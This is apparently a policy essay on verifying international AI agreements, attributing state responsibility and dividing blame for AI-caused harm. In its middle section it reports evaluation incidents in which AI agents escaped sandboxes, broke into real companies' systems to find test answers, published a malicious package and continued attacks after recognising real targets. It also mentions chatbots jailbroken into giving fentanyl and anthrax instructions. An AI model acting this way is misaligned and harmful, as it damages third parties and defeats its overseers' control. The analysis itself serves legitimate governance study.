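Other states can see a country's public launch dates and statements, and roughly how much computing power it has. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Spies and defectors may supply the rest, but a treaty can't depend on them.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance more directly. Three are technical and still need substantial research: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. States could use the other three now: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. However, these work only if somebody reveals information, deliberately or by accident.

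Their analysis also suggests that a duty to run named tests is easier to verify than a ban on using any untested system. Inspectors checking the duty only have to confirm that A ran the tests it declared and reported the true results. To verify the ban, they would also have to rule out hidden models and hidden data centres. A treaty needs both rules, since otherwise A could test one model and use another.

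Confirming a test result is hard because, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors must know they are testing the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must measure something that matters. A sealed-off area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help with the first two problems, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government. Chips can't solve the third problem, which is one for the science of testing.

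Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because on-site inspectors can often do what the technology cannot yet do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The precedents Scher cites are mixed. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the US government on US soil. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

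Inspectors whom a company chooses will not reassure a rival government, as Wagman (2026) argues about evaluators inside American laboratories in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman concludes that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the sensible choice. Inspectors therefore need to know how much an imperfect indicator should change their minds.

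### How far a flag should move an inspector

Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is knowingly cutting corners. An indicator flags 70% of states that do this and 15% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 would be cutting corners, and the indicator would flag 140 of them. It would also flag 120 of the 800 careful states. Since 140 of the 260 flagged states would be cutting corners, a flag should raise the inspector's estimate to about 54%.

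If a second indicator, with the same error rates but independent of the first, also flags the state, the probability that the state is cutting corners rises to about 84%, because 98 corner-cutters and 18 careful states of the 260 would get both flags. That is strong evidence, but about one in six of the states with two flags would still be careful.

The 84% figure is right only if the flags are independent, and often they aren't. City AM and The Decoder both reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time, but both relied on the same *Financial Times* article. An inspector who had read all three would have only one flag, and should stay at 54%.

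Flags can also share an innocent cause. A laboratory that automates its testing may finish sooner and drop some older manual tests, which raises two flags at once. Suppose that among careful states with one flag, 60% also have the other, and that among corner-cutters with one flag, 85% do. Then 119 corner-cutters and 72 careful states have both flags, and the probability that a state with both is cutting corners rises only to about 62%. Brundage and colleagues address this problem at level 4 by using several audit teams with no shared dependencies.

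Clean results also count as evidence. If the first indicator flags the state and an independent second one does not, the estimated probability that the state is cutting corners falls back to about 29%. An inspector who checks six independent indicators and gets two flags should end up at about 8%, well below the starting point. Leaving the four clean results out of the report would raise the estimate to 84%. Such selective reporting is a danger when a rival compiles the evidence, because about 22% of careful states would get at least two flags out of six by chance.

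States will also learn what inspectors look for. If half of the corner-cutting states that the indicator used to catch learn to fake a clean result, the indicator will flag only 35% of the states that cut corners. A flag would then raise the estimated probability that a state is cutting corners from 20% to 37%, and a clean result would lower it only to 16%.

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for states. The example also leaves out governments that skip tests out of ignorance, even though they show most of the same indicators. Only an overruled warning, a risk estimate or a witness is likely to show that officials knew the risk.

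At 54%, an inspector has good reason to ask questions but little reason to accuse anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious laboratory or activity more closely. That investigation should use a different kind of evidence from the evidence that first raised suspicion. For example, if the first flag was a short testing period, interviewing staff will add more than collecting more dates.

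### The documentation problem

The most incriminating document in State A's files is its scientists' estimate of the risk with and without the tests, which a careful government would want to have. The estimate proves that A knew the risk, whereas without it A might look merely negligent. A treaty that punishes states for knowing the risk therefore gives governments a reason not to ask for such estimates, and they lose information that might have changed their minds.

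This has happened in other dangerous industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though the industry formally complied with safety procedures.

Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation lowers a developer's legal exposure. They rely partly on research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This is convincing for a developer whose records show care. But State A's records show that it knew skipping the tests would quadruple the risk and skipped them anyway, so its lawyers would probably prefer that it had kept no records.

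### Making ignorance expensive

The simplest remedy is to require governments to assess the risk, so that having no estimate is itself a breach. In the race between A and B, a state that cuts corners alone gains 2, so an expected penalty of 3 deters it. But if the penalty applies only to governments with a written estimate, A can skip both the estimate and the tests and keep its gain. An expected penalty of 3 for having no estimate prevents this. The fine for a missing estimate can be smaller than the fine for skipped tests, because a missing document is easier to detect. If inspectors catch nine in ten missing estimates but only one in ten skipped tests, a fine of about 3.3 for a missing estimate deters as well as a fine of 30 for skipped tests.

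However, a government can comply by ordering a reassuring estimate. A's scientists might write 3% when they believe the figure is 8%, and the case for testing would nearly disappear. The duty should therefore cover the underlying results, the reasons for the decision and any written dissent. A would also have to file a fingerprint of the documents at the time, so that nobody could rewrite them later without detection.

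Another remedy is adverse inference, the presumption that a missing record would have counted against the state. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can similarly treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A treaty can also make the refusal itself a breach.

A missing record is stronger evidence of corner-cutting when careful states rarely fail to produce it. Suppose 80% of corner-cutters withhold a record, but so do 40% of careful states, because they have military secrets to protect or nobody told them to keep it. An inspector who was 20% confident that a state was cutting corners should then be only 33% confident after finding the record missing. If the treaty names the record in advance and provides a secure way to show it, perhaps only 5% of careful states will fail to produce it, and the inspector's confidence should rise from 20% to 80%. Adverse inference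 is therefore fair only when the treaty lists the required records clearly and provides a way to protect secrets.

Both remedies punish a party for staying silent, while a safe harbour rewards it for voluntarily disclosing information by promising not to use that information to punish it. The best-known precedent is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Barkett and colleagues recommend as a model for AI because it is anonymous and no-fault. Pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty for an inadvertent breach. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

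That exception matters for State A because it skipped its tests deliberately. A treaty that copied the aviation scheme directly would protect a negligent state but not a reckless one. If the treaty dropped the exception, though, A could skip its tests, report that it had done so, and carry on without penalty.

A better safe harbour would protect state A only if it reported the skipped tests before using the system and then ran them. State A would lose its head start and end up with 44, the same as a careful state. If the expected penalty for staying silent were 3, silence would leave it with 43, so it should report. If the expected penalty were only 1, silence would leave it with 45, and it would do better not to report. Safe harbour therefore works only when a state has a real chance of being caught, and it cannot replace inspections.

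Aviation also has many thousands of pilots, so a report can be anonymous. With two racing states, everybody would know whose report it was, and the rival might read it. B could learn from a failed test that A was behind schedule, or how powerful A's system had become. A neutral body would have to receive the details and pass on only what others need to protect themselves. Other states could not use the report as evidence against A, though they could still act on anything they learned independently.

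Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour, for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. States should find this easier to accept, because it protects the people who look for problems without excusing the government that caused them. For governments, the order of penalties matters most. A state that reports a skipped test and then runs it should fare better than one whose files reveal that it decided to skip a test, and a state with no files should fare worst.

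## Assigning blame after harm or a near miss

Inspections will sometimes fail, and governments will learn that a state cut corners only after its system has done harm, or has escaped without doing any. They should then ask, in this order:

1. Whose system was it?
2. Was the conduct behind the event the state's own?
3. Did the state take less care than it owed?
4. How much of the blame belongs to its rival?

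The rival comes last so that State A has to explain what its own laboratory did before it discusses State B. The third question also protects a careful government whose system fails anyway.

### Whose system was it?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model powered it. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. In the meantime, as Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out, Hugging Face could not tell whether it was dealing with criminals, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. If the target had been B's power grid during a crisis with A, B would have had enough time in those five days to retaliate against the wrong country.

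OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability, and it meant to keep the models off the internet. Without being told to, the agents got online through flaws in a shared tool for installing software, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Headlines called the agents "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who disagreed, saying that OpenAI had given the agent a task and it had cheated to complete it.

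OpenAI's post and the technical report that OpenAI published with it show who knew what before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages in the shared tool and reach the internet | One internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
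| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks the tool offline; OpenAI closes the holes it has found and resumes testing | The leaders handling the outage did not realise how significant the messages were |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody had noticed |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

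OpenAI therefore had warnings, but by its own account they didn't reach its leaders in a form those leaders understood. That is closer to Three Mile Island than to State A, and it suggests negligence more than recklessness. Some evidence supports a harsher view. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. Vinh Nguyen said, in a discussion recorded in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face hack may affect the geopolitics of AI*, that people in the field had expected such an event without knowing when or where. This makes it hard to call the breakout unforeseeable, but it doesn't show that the people who resumed testing on 7 July knew they were taking a serious risk. To call it reckless *racing*, one would also have to show that they resumed because they feared a rival. OpenAI says it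 runs such tests to find out what safeguards its models need.

The breakout led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

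In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued the attack after recognising that the company was real. In the second, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a newer model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

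Google had a similar case. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. By then Anthropic had searched far more of its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the cases as a failure of the testing supply chain, because one contractor built every environment involved.

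Using a contractor only slightly complicates who is responsible. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and other governments should expect a state to do the same. If state A hires a firm to build its tests and the firm leaves a connection open, A chose the firm and could have checked its work.

Detection is a bigger problem. Anthropic had managed to reach two of its three victims, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not been honest, perhaps nobody would have asked whose system it was.

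### When conduct counts as a state's own

The best-documented of these cases involved two American companies. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that one of them, Hugging Face, is based in the United States. But the agents could have entered a French ministry in much the same way, and anyone in the world could have installed the package from the public registry. If the agents had harmed a foreign state, whether the United States was responsible would have depended on the rules of attribution in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility.

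The simplest rule is that whatever a ministry, an army or a government laboratory does in its official capacity is the state's own conduct, even if it exceeds its orders. A could not escape responsibility by saying that a general had cancelled the tests without permission. The same rule applies to a private firm that exercises public authority under a state's law, such as a company that A authorises to certify AI systems as safe.

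The conduct of other private firms is harder to attribute to a state. It counts as the state's if the firms act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice has interpreted this narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By this standard, A would not become responsible for a company's training run by subsidising it or supplying the chips, but it would if it ordered the company to skip the tests and finish by June. It is less clear whether a government contract with an impossible deadline would be enough. A treaty could settle the matter by treating any project that a government funds and schedules as the government's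 own.

A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's first breach was its failure to protect the building. Once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the International Court of Justice treated the militants' acts as Iran's. If a company's agents stole B's secrets by accident and A's government decided to keep them, A would probably be responsible for the theft.

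That leaves cases where a state merely failed to restrain a firm, in which the firm's conduct isn't attributable to the state but the failure to restrain it is. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that attributing such failures is much simpler than governments seem to think. If a state had a duty to stop a cyber operation and did not, the omission is that of its own authorities, so nobody has to prove that the state controlled the hackers. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* likewise considers what a state fails to do while a system is still in development.

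Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing rejected this as a smear. Even if the agencies are right, awareness does not mean that the government ordered or controlled the extraction. It would support a complaint that China had failed to restrain its companies, if China had a duty to do so, but not a complaint that China had done the extracting.

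In the imagined French case, the intrusion would not count as conduct of the US government, because a private company was running its own test. France would have to show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger and did not take reasonable steps. The United States is among the governments that doubt whether a general duty of diligence applies in cyberspace. Showing that it knew or should have known would have been difficult in July 2026 but would be easier now, because every government with a leading AI company on its territory has heard what happened. A government that still asks nothing about how those companies contain their tests would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the next breakout.

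A state may also fall short by leaving gaps in its law. HSF Kramer explains that under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Another offence covers people who are reckless about the damage from an act, but only if they did the act knowingly. An operator who did not know what an AI agent was doing would probably commit neither offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore asks whether it should be a crime to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly. Victims could still sue, since a civil claim for negligence does not require intent.

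### How the label changed the verdict

In April 1979 anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a biological weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, so the government could not admit the accident without admitting the programme. It blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but never brought a formal complaint to the UN Security Council, as the convention allowed. The denials lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Researchers led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

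A state that cuts corners on a forbidden AI weapon would have the same reason to lie. Promising leniency for accidents is unlikely to help, because building the weapon is a more serious offence than the accident.

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 was part of a lawful power station, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Other governments treated the disaster as an accident, and by the end of September they had adopted two conventions, one requiring a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them and one on assistance in an emergency. The Soviet Union signed both. No state brought a claim against it, although fallout had damaged farming across Europe. The Soviet Union had not joined any treaty on nuclear liability, and governments with reactors of their own may not have wanted to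 set a precedent. Canada had earlier won compensation from the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954, which was covered by a treaty imposing liability without fault.

Calling Chernobyl an accident made it easier to cooperate, but it also obscured some of the conduct behind it. The operators had disabled safety systems to carry out a delayed test, and the reactor's designers had known of a dangerous flaw in its control rods. The notification convention applies only once a release of radioactive material is happening or likely, so it does not cover a near miss that stays inside the plant.

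In February 2018 Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack of June 2017 and called it reckless. Russian military hackers had hidden destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the total cost at about $10 billion. The attack on Ukraine was plainly misuse, while the damage elsewhere was at least reckless. When it blamed Russia, the White House did not name any rule of international law that Russia had broken. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, the European Union followed in 2020, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. Russia denied responsibility and paid no compensation.

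Russia's anti-satellite test of November 2021 is closer to reckless racing. Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. Russia presumably did not want to hurt its own cosmonauts, but it took an avoidable risk to test a weapon. The US government called the test reckless.

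Russia replied that the debris was no threat and that the United States, China and India had destroyed satellites too. No lawsuit or compensation followed. But in April 2022 the United States, which had begun by accusing Russia, promised not to conduct such tests itself. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which isn't binding.

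### Dividing the blame between A and B

Suppose A and B both skip their tests, and an AI system then causes a catastrophe in State C, which was not racing. C loses $140 billion. The disaster destroys the evidence, so nobody can tell whose system caused it.

When both states cut corners, the risk is 14 percentage points. Each state's decision added six, and the other two would have existed anyway. The chance that A's decision caused the catastrophe is therefore 6 in 14, or about 43%. The chance for B is the same, and there is a 14% chance that the catastrophe would have happened anyway.

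A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would find against neither state. Each could correctly say that its own corner-cutting probably did not cause the disaster, even though there is an 86% chance that one state's did. If only A had cut corners, the chance that its corner-cutting caused the disaster would be 6 in 8, or 75%, and it would lose. It can't be right that a second state's recklessness lets the first escape liability.

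Dividing the loss according to shares of the risk avoids this. A and B would each owe $60 billion. If states pay only for fault, C bears the remaining $20 billion. Under strict liability, A and B would split that amount too, paying $70 billion each. Strict liability is fairer to C because C was never in the race.

C would still have to collect from both. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) offers an alternative for when several states contribute to a single, indivisible injury. Each owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that has paid in full can recover from the others. C could claim the whole $140 billion from A, and A would then have to pursue B. The University of Amsterdam's *Presentation of the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility at the United Nations* (2019) explains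 that the aim is to help victims who cannot prove how much damage each state did. The *Corfu Channel* case provides some support, because the court made Albania pay for all the British losses it had assessed, although it never established who had laid the mines.

The principles bind nobody, because scholars wrote them and they include new interpretations of the law. They are also written for cases in which each state contributed to the injury, but if only one system escaped, one of the two states contributed nothing. International law prescribes no particular test of causation, so a tribunal has some freedom and might borrow from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could show that he was not to blame. If a treaty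 set the same rule, A and B would each have a strong reason to keep records that could clear them.

The objection that the system's owner should bear all the liability is mostly right when the owner is known. If surviving records show that A owned the system, A should compensate C. In the worked example of the race, A gained just as much from cutting corners whatever B did, so B's recklessness did not cause A's. But B took the same risk and was lucky, so it should face the same penalty as A for skipping its tests, even though it owes C nothing for the catastrophe. When the owner is unknown, this rule would not help C, and it would reward whichever state had deleted its records.

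Another view, that the state that started the race should bear all the blame, depends on whether A's example changed B's conduct. If B was careful until A stopped being careful, A helped to cause B's six points as well as its own, but going first makes no difference if B would have skipped its tests anyway. The online experiment with paired players gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Seeing a rival take the unsafe option raised a player's chance of doing the same from 50% to about 70%. On those figures, two in seven of B's unsafe decisions would be due to A. Moving that part of B's share to A gives about 55% for A and 31% for B, with the same 14% left over.

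Even that may be too generous to B, which could have refused to copy A. The adjustment should also apply only between A and B. C should not have to wait for its money while they argue about who started it, which rivals rarely agree on.

### Leaders and engineers

Blame tends to fall on the people nearest the controls. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Chernobyl's director, its chief engineer and the deputy who had supervised the test to ten years each in a labour camp. The reactor's designers did not stand trial, although the flaw in the control rods had come to light at another plant in 1983. International experts at first blamed mainly the operators and did not give more weight to the design until 1992. After the Uber crash, prosecutors in Arizona decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

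In State A, most of the blame belongs to the officials who saw both risk figures and cancelled the tests. The scientists deserve credit for producing the figures. If they then trained the system without objecting, they share some responsibility, but much less than those who gave the order. Their share would be larger if they had knowingly given the officials a falsely low figure.

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. That advice looks bad in hindsight, but they saw only part of the situation, and punishing them would mainly teach the next shift not to put its advice in writing. Anthropic calls its approach a blameless postmortem, meaning a review that looks for causes without punishing individuals. This suits people who made an honest mistake, but not a minister who read a warning and overruled it because of B's launch date.

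International law offers few ways to punish the minister. Individuals can be responsible even when their state is too, but recklessly endangering other countries with AI is not an international crime, and serving heads of government and foreign ministers have immunity in foreign courts. Punishment would normally have to come from A's own courts or voters.

### When "reckless" becomes an insult

Each racing government has an obvious reason to call its rivals reckless. Much of the public argument between the United States and China already works this way. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Ten days later, according to ABC News, Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI must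 always remain under human control. Neither Trump's desire to win nor Xi's desire for control shows whether a particular laboratory ran its tests.

Some critics call their own side reckless. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the claim that America must race recklessly or lose ground to China a self-serving con, citing an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks at his own company. Evidence like this deserves more attention than a rival's press release because the speaker gains less from the accusation, though insiders can be wrong too.

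A government that calls its rival reckless should have to say which precaution the rival skipped, how it knows, and what evidence shows that the rival's officials knew of the risk. It should answer the same questions about its own laboratories. The United States was more persuasive about anti-satellite tests after it gave up its own. If neither government will go first, countries outside the race can send both the same questions and publish the replies.

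## Dealing with developers in the rival country

The scientists and engineers at a laboratory know better than anyone else which precautions it has skipped. So if State B learns that State A has cancelled its tests, B has to decide how to treat the people who build A's system. That decision will depend on whether B sees A's conduct as misuse, an accident in the making or reckless racing.

### Suspects, colleagues and witnesses

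If A is building a weapon to use against B, A's developers are suspects. B can refuse to sell them chips, blacklist their companies, deny them visas and tell its own scientists to avoid them. B loses little by this, because it would not trust what they said anyway, and any delay to the weapon gives it more time to defend itself.

If A's government doesn't understand the danger, B should treat A's developers as colleagues. They don't want a catastrophe either, so B should send them safety methods, tell them about its own near misses and invite them to conferences.

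The developers in a reckless state are harder to classify. A's laboratory built the dangerous system, so it is the source of the risk. But its scientists calculated the figures of 2% and 8%, which makes them the best witnesses to what A's officials knew. Some of them might slow the project by objecting, resigning or refusing to train the system without the tests. B loses those witnesses if it treats the whole laboratory as suspects, but treating everyone there as a colleague may help managers who knowingly took the risk.

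### The American chip rule

The United States treats Chinese developers mainly as suspects. In January 2025 it put Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.AI, on its main trade blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. A year later it relaxed one restriction. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that from 15 January 2026 officials would consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions covered American supply and checks on customers, among other things.

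Policy tightened again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, in effect since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

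BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule is meant to protect sensitive technology from uses that threaten US national security. This frames the danger as misuse, and the rule follows that framing closely. It applies based on where the customer is based and how much computing power it uses, so a Chinese company needs the same licence however many safety tests it runs.

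The rule may slow some companies considerably. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu missed its planned November release date for its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay the launch further, into 2027.

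All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. It also doesn't measure safety. Moonshot could spend the extra six months on testing, but the rule gives it no reason to, and a company that is already late may be tempted to drop tests to catch up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard gambles if it is hostile enough and still has a decent chance of winning. Chip controls that put a rival behind but leave it a decent chance of winning could therefore make it more reckless.

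### Safety work at Chinese developers

In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Thorbecke (2026) reports that leading Chinese companies became more serious about safety in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its new model Hy4. The card included outside evaluations of the gravest risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek had outside assessors check whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system, and Moonshot made its latest model worse at hacking. Zhipu reviewed the security of one model before releasing its weights (the numbers needed to run it) in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship closed.

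These companies started out publishing few safety reports. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

Some of the new measures would do nothing to stop a system from escaping. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, which protects against misuse by customers. DeepSeek's assessment is more relevant to loss of control. A report's timing also affects what it proves. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the system cards "in the coming days", so publication came too late for outsiders to raise objections before the launch.

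The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, was much more sceptical in late 2025. Its researchers got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The group doubted that Chinese scientists, however sincere, could push against their government's priorities. According to an official commentary it quoted, one purpose of a new Chinese safety framework was to win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

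The newer evidence weakens this criticism but does not refute it. The chatbot tests involved older models and measured resistance to misuse. But a company that wanted foreign customers might publish a system card whether or not it took the risks seriously. A foreign government could learn more by asking whether a bad result had ever delayed a launch. Thorbecke also sees reason to expect some sincerity, because the Communist Party has little interest in machines that might threaten its grip on power.

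### How American developers look from China

Chinese officials have treated American developers with suspicion too. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would give away secrets. Thorbecke notes that officials publicly dismiss talk of existential danger as American fearmongering. This is understandable from Beijing's perspective, because Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control, has also called for curbs on China's AI development. His warnings can therefore look like a way to hold a competitor back.

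Some Chinese researchers share this distrust. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. The following month Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were a large part of why he left.

Others in China want to work with American developers. Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who said that AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. His company is on the American blacklist, but it could also be a partner on safety. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the two countries could cooperate narrowly on safety without trusting each other or sharing their best models. Both would gain from containing an AI-driven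 cyber incident before it spread through widely used software.

### Staff who oppose the race

On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing such research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

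*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies the list of signatories, which had 1,134 names on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, who had argued over the word "accident" in 2023. thezvi quotes an estimate that the signatories in a slightly later count made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

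Critics attacked the statement from both sides. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists complaints that it was virtue signalling, that it was naive about China, and that big companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. Others asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy civilisation, complained that the wording was too soft. He compared it to engineers' announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commutes when they know it may collapse.

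O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, answered the charge of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He signed because he agreed with the statement and believed that the signatories he knew were sincere. Most of them probably were, but the statement was still not a rebellion, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped to shape its language. Signing was easy because nobody had to slow down. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a much more powerful model.

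Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, gave up more. He resigned in early September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". *AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Pioneer, 2026) adds his explanation that they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

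Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

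This testimony would be very useful to an inspector applying the four-part test for reckless racing, because it shows that people at the companies knew of a serious risk and gives competition as their reason for taking it. But none of the reports names a precaution that either company had available and skipped. The testimony is also about companies, so it can't show what the US government knew. It gives the inspector good reason to ask Coxon, Hubinger and Marks which tests their employers had dropped.

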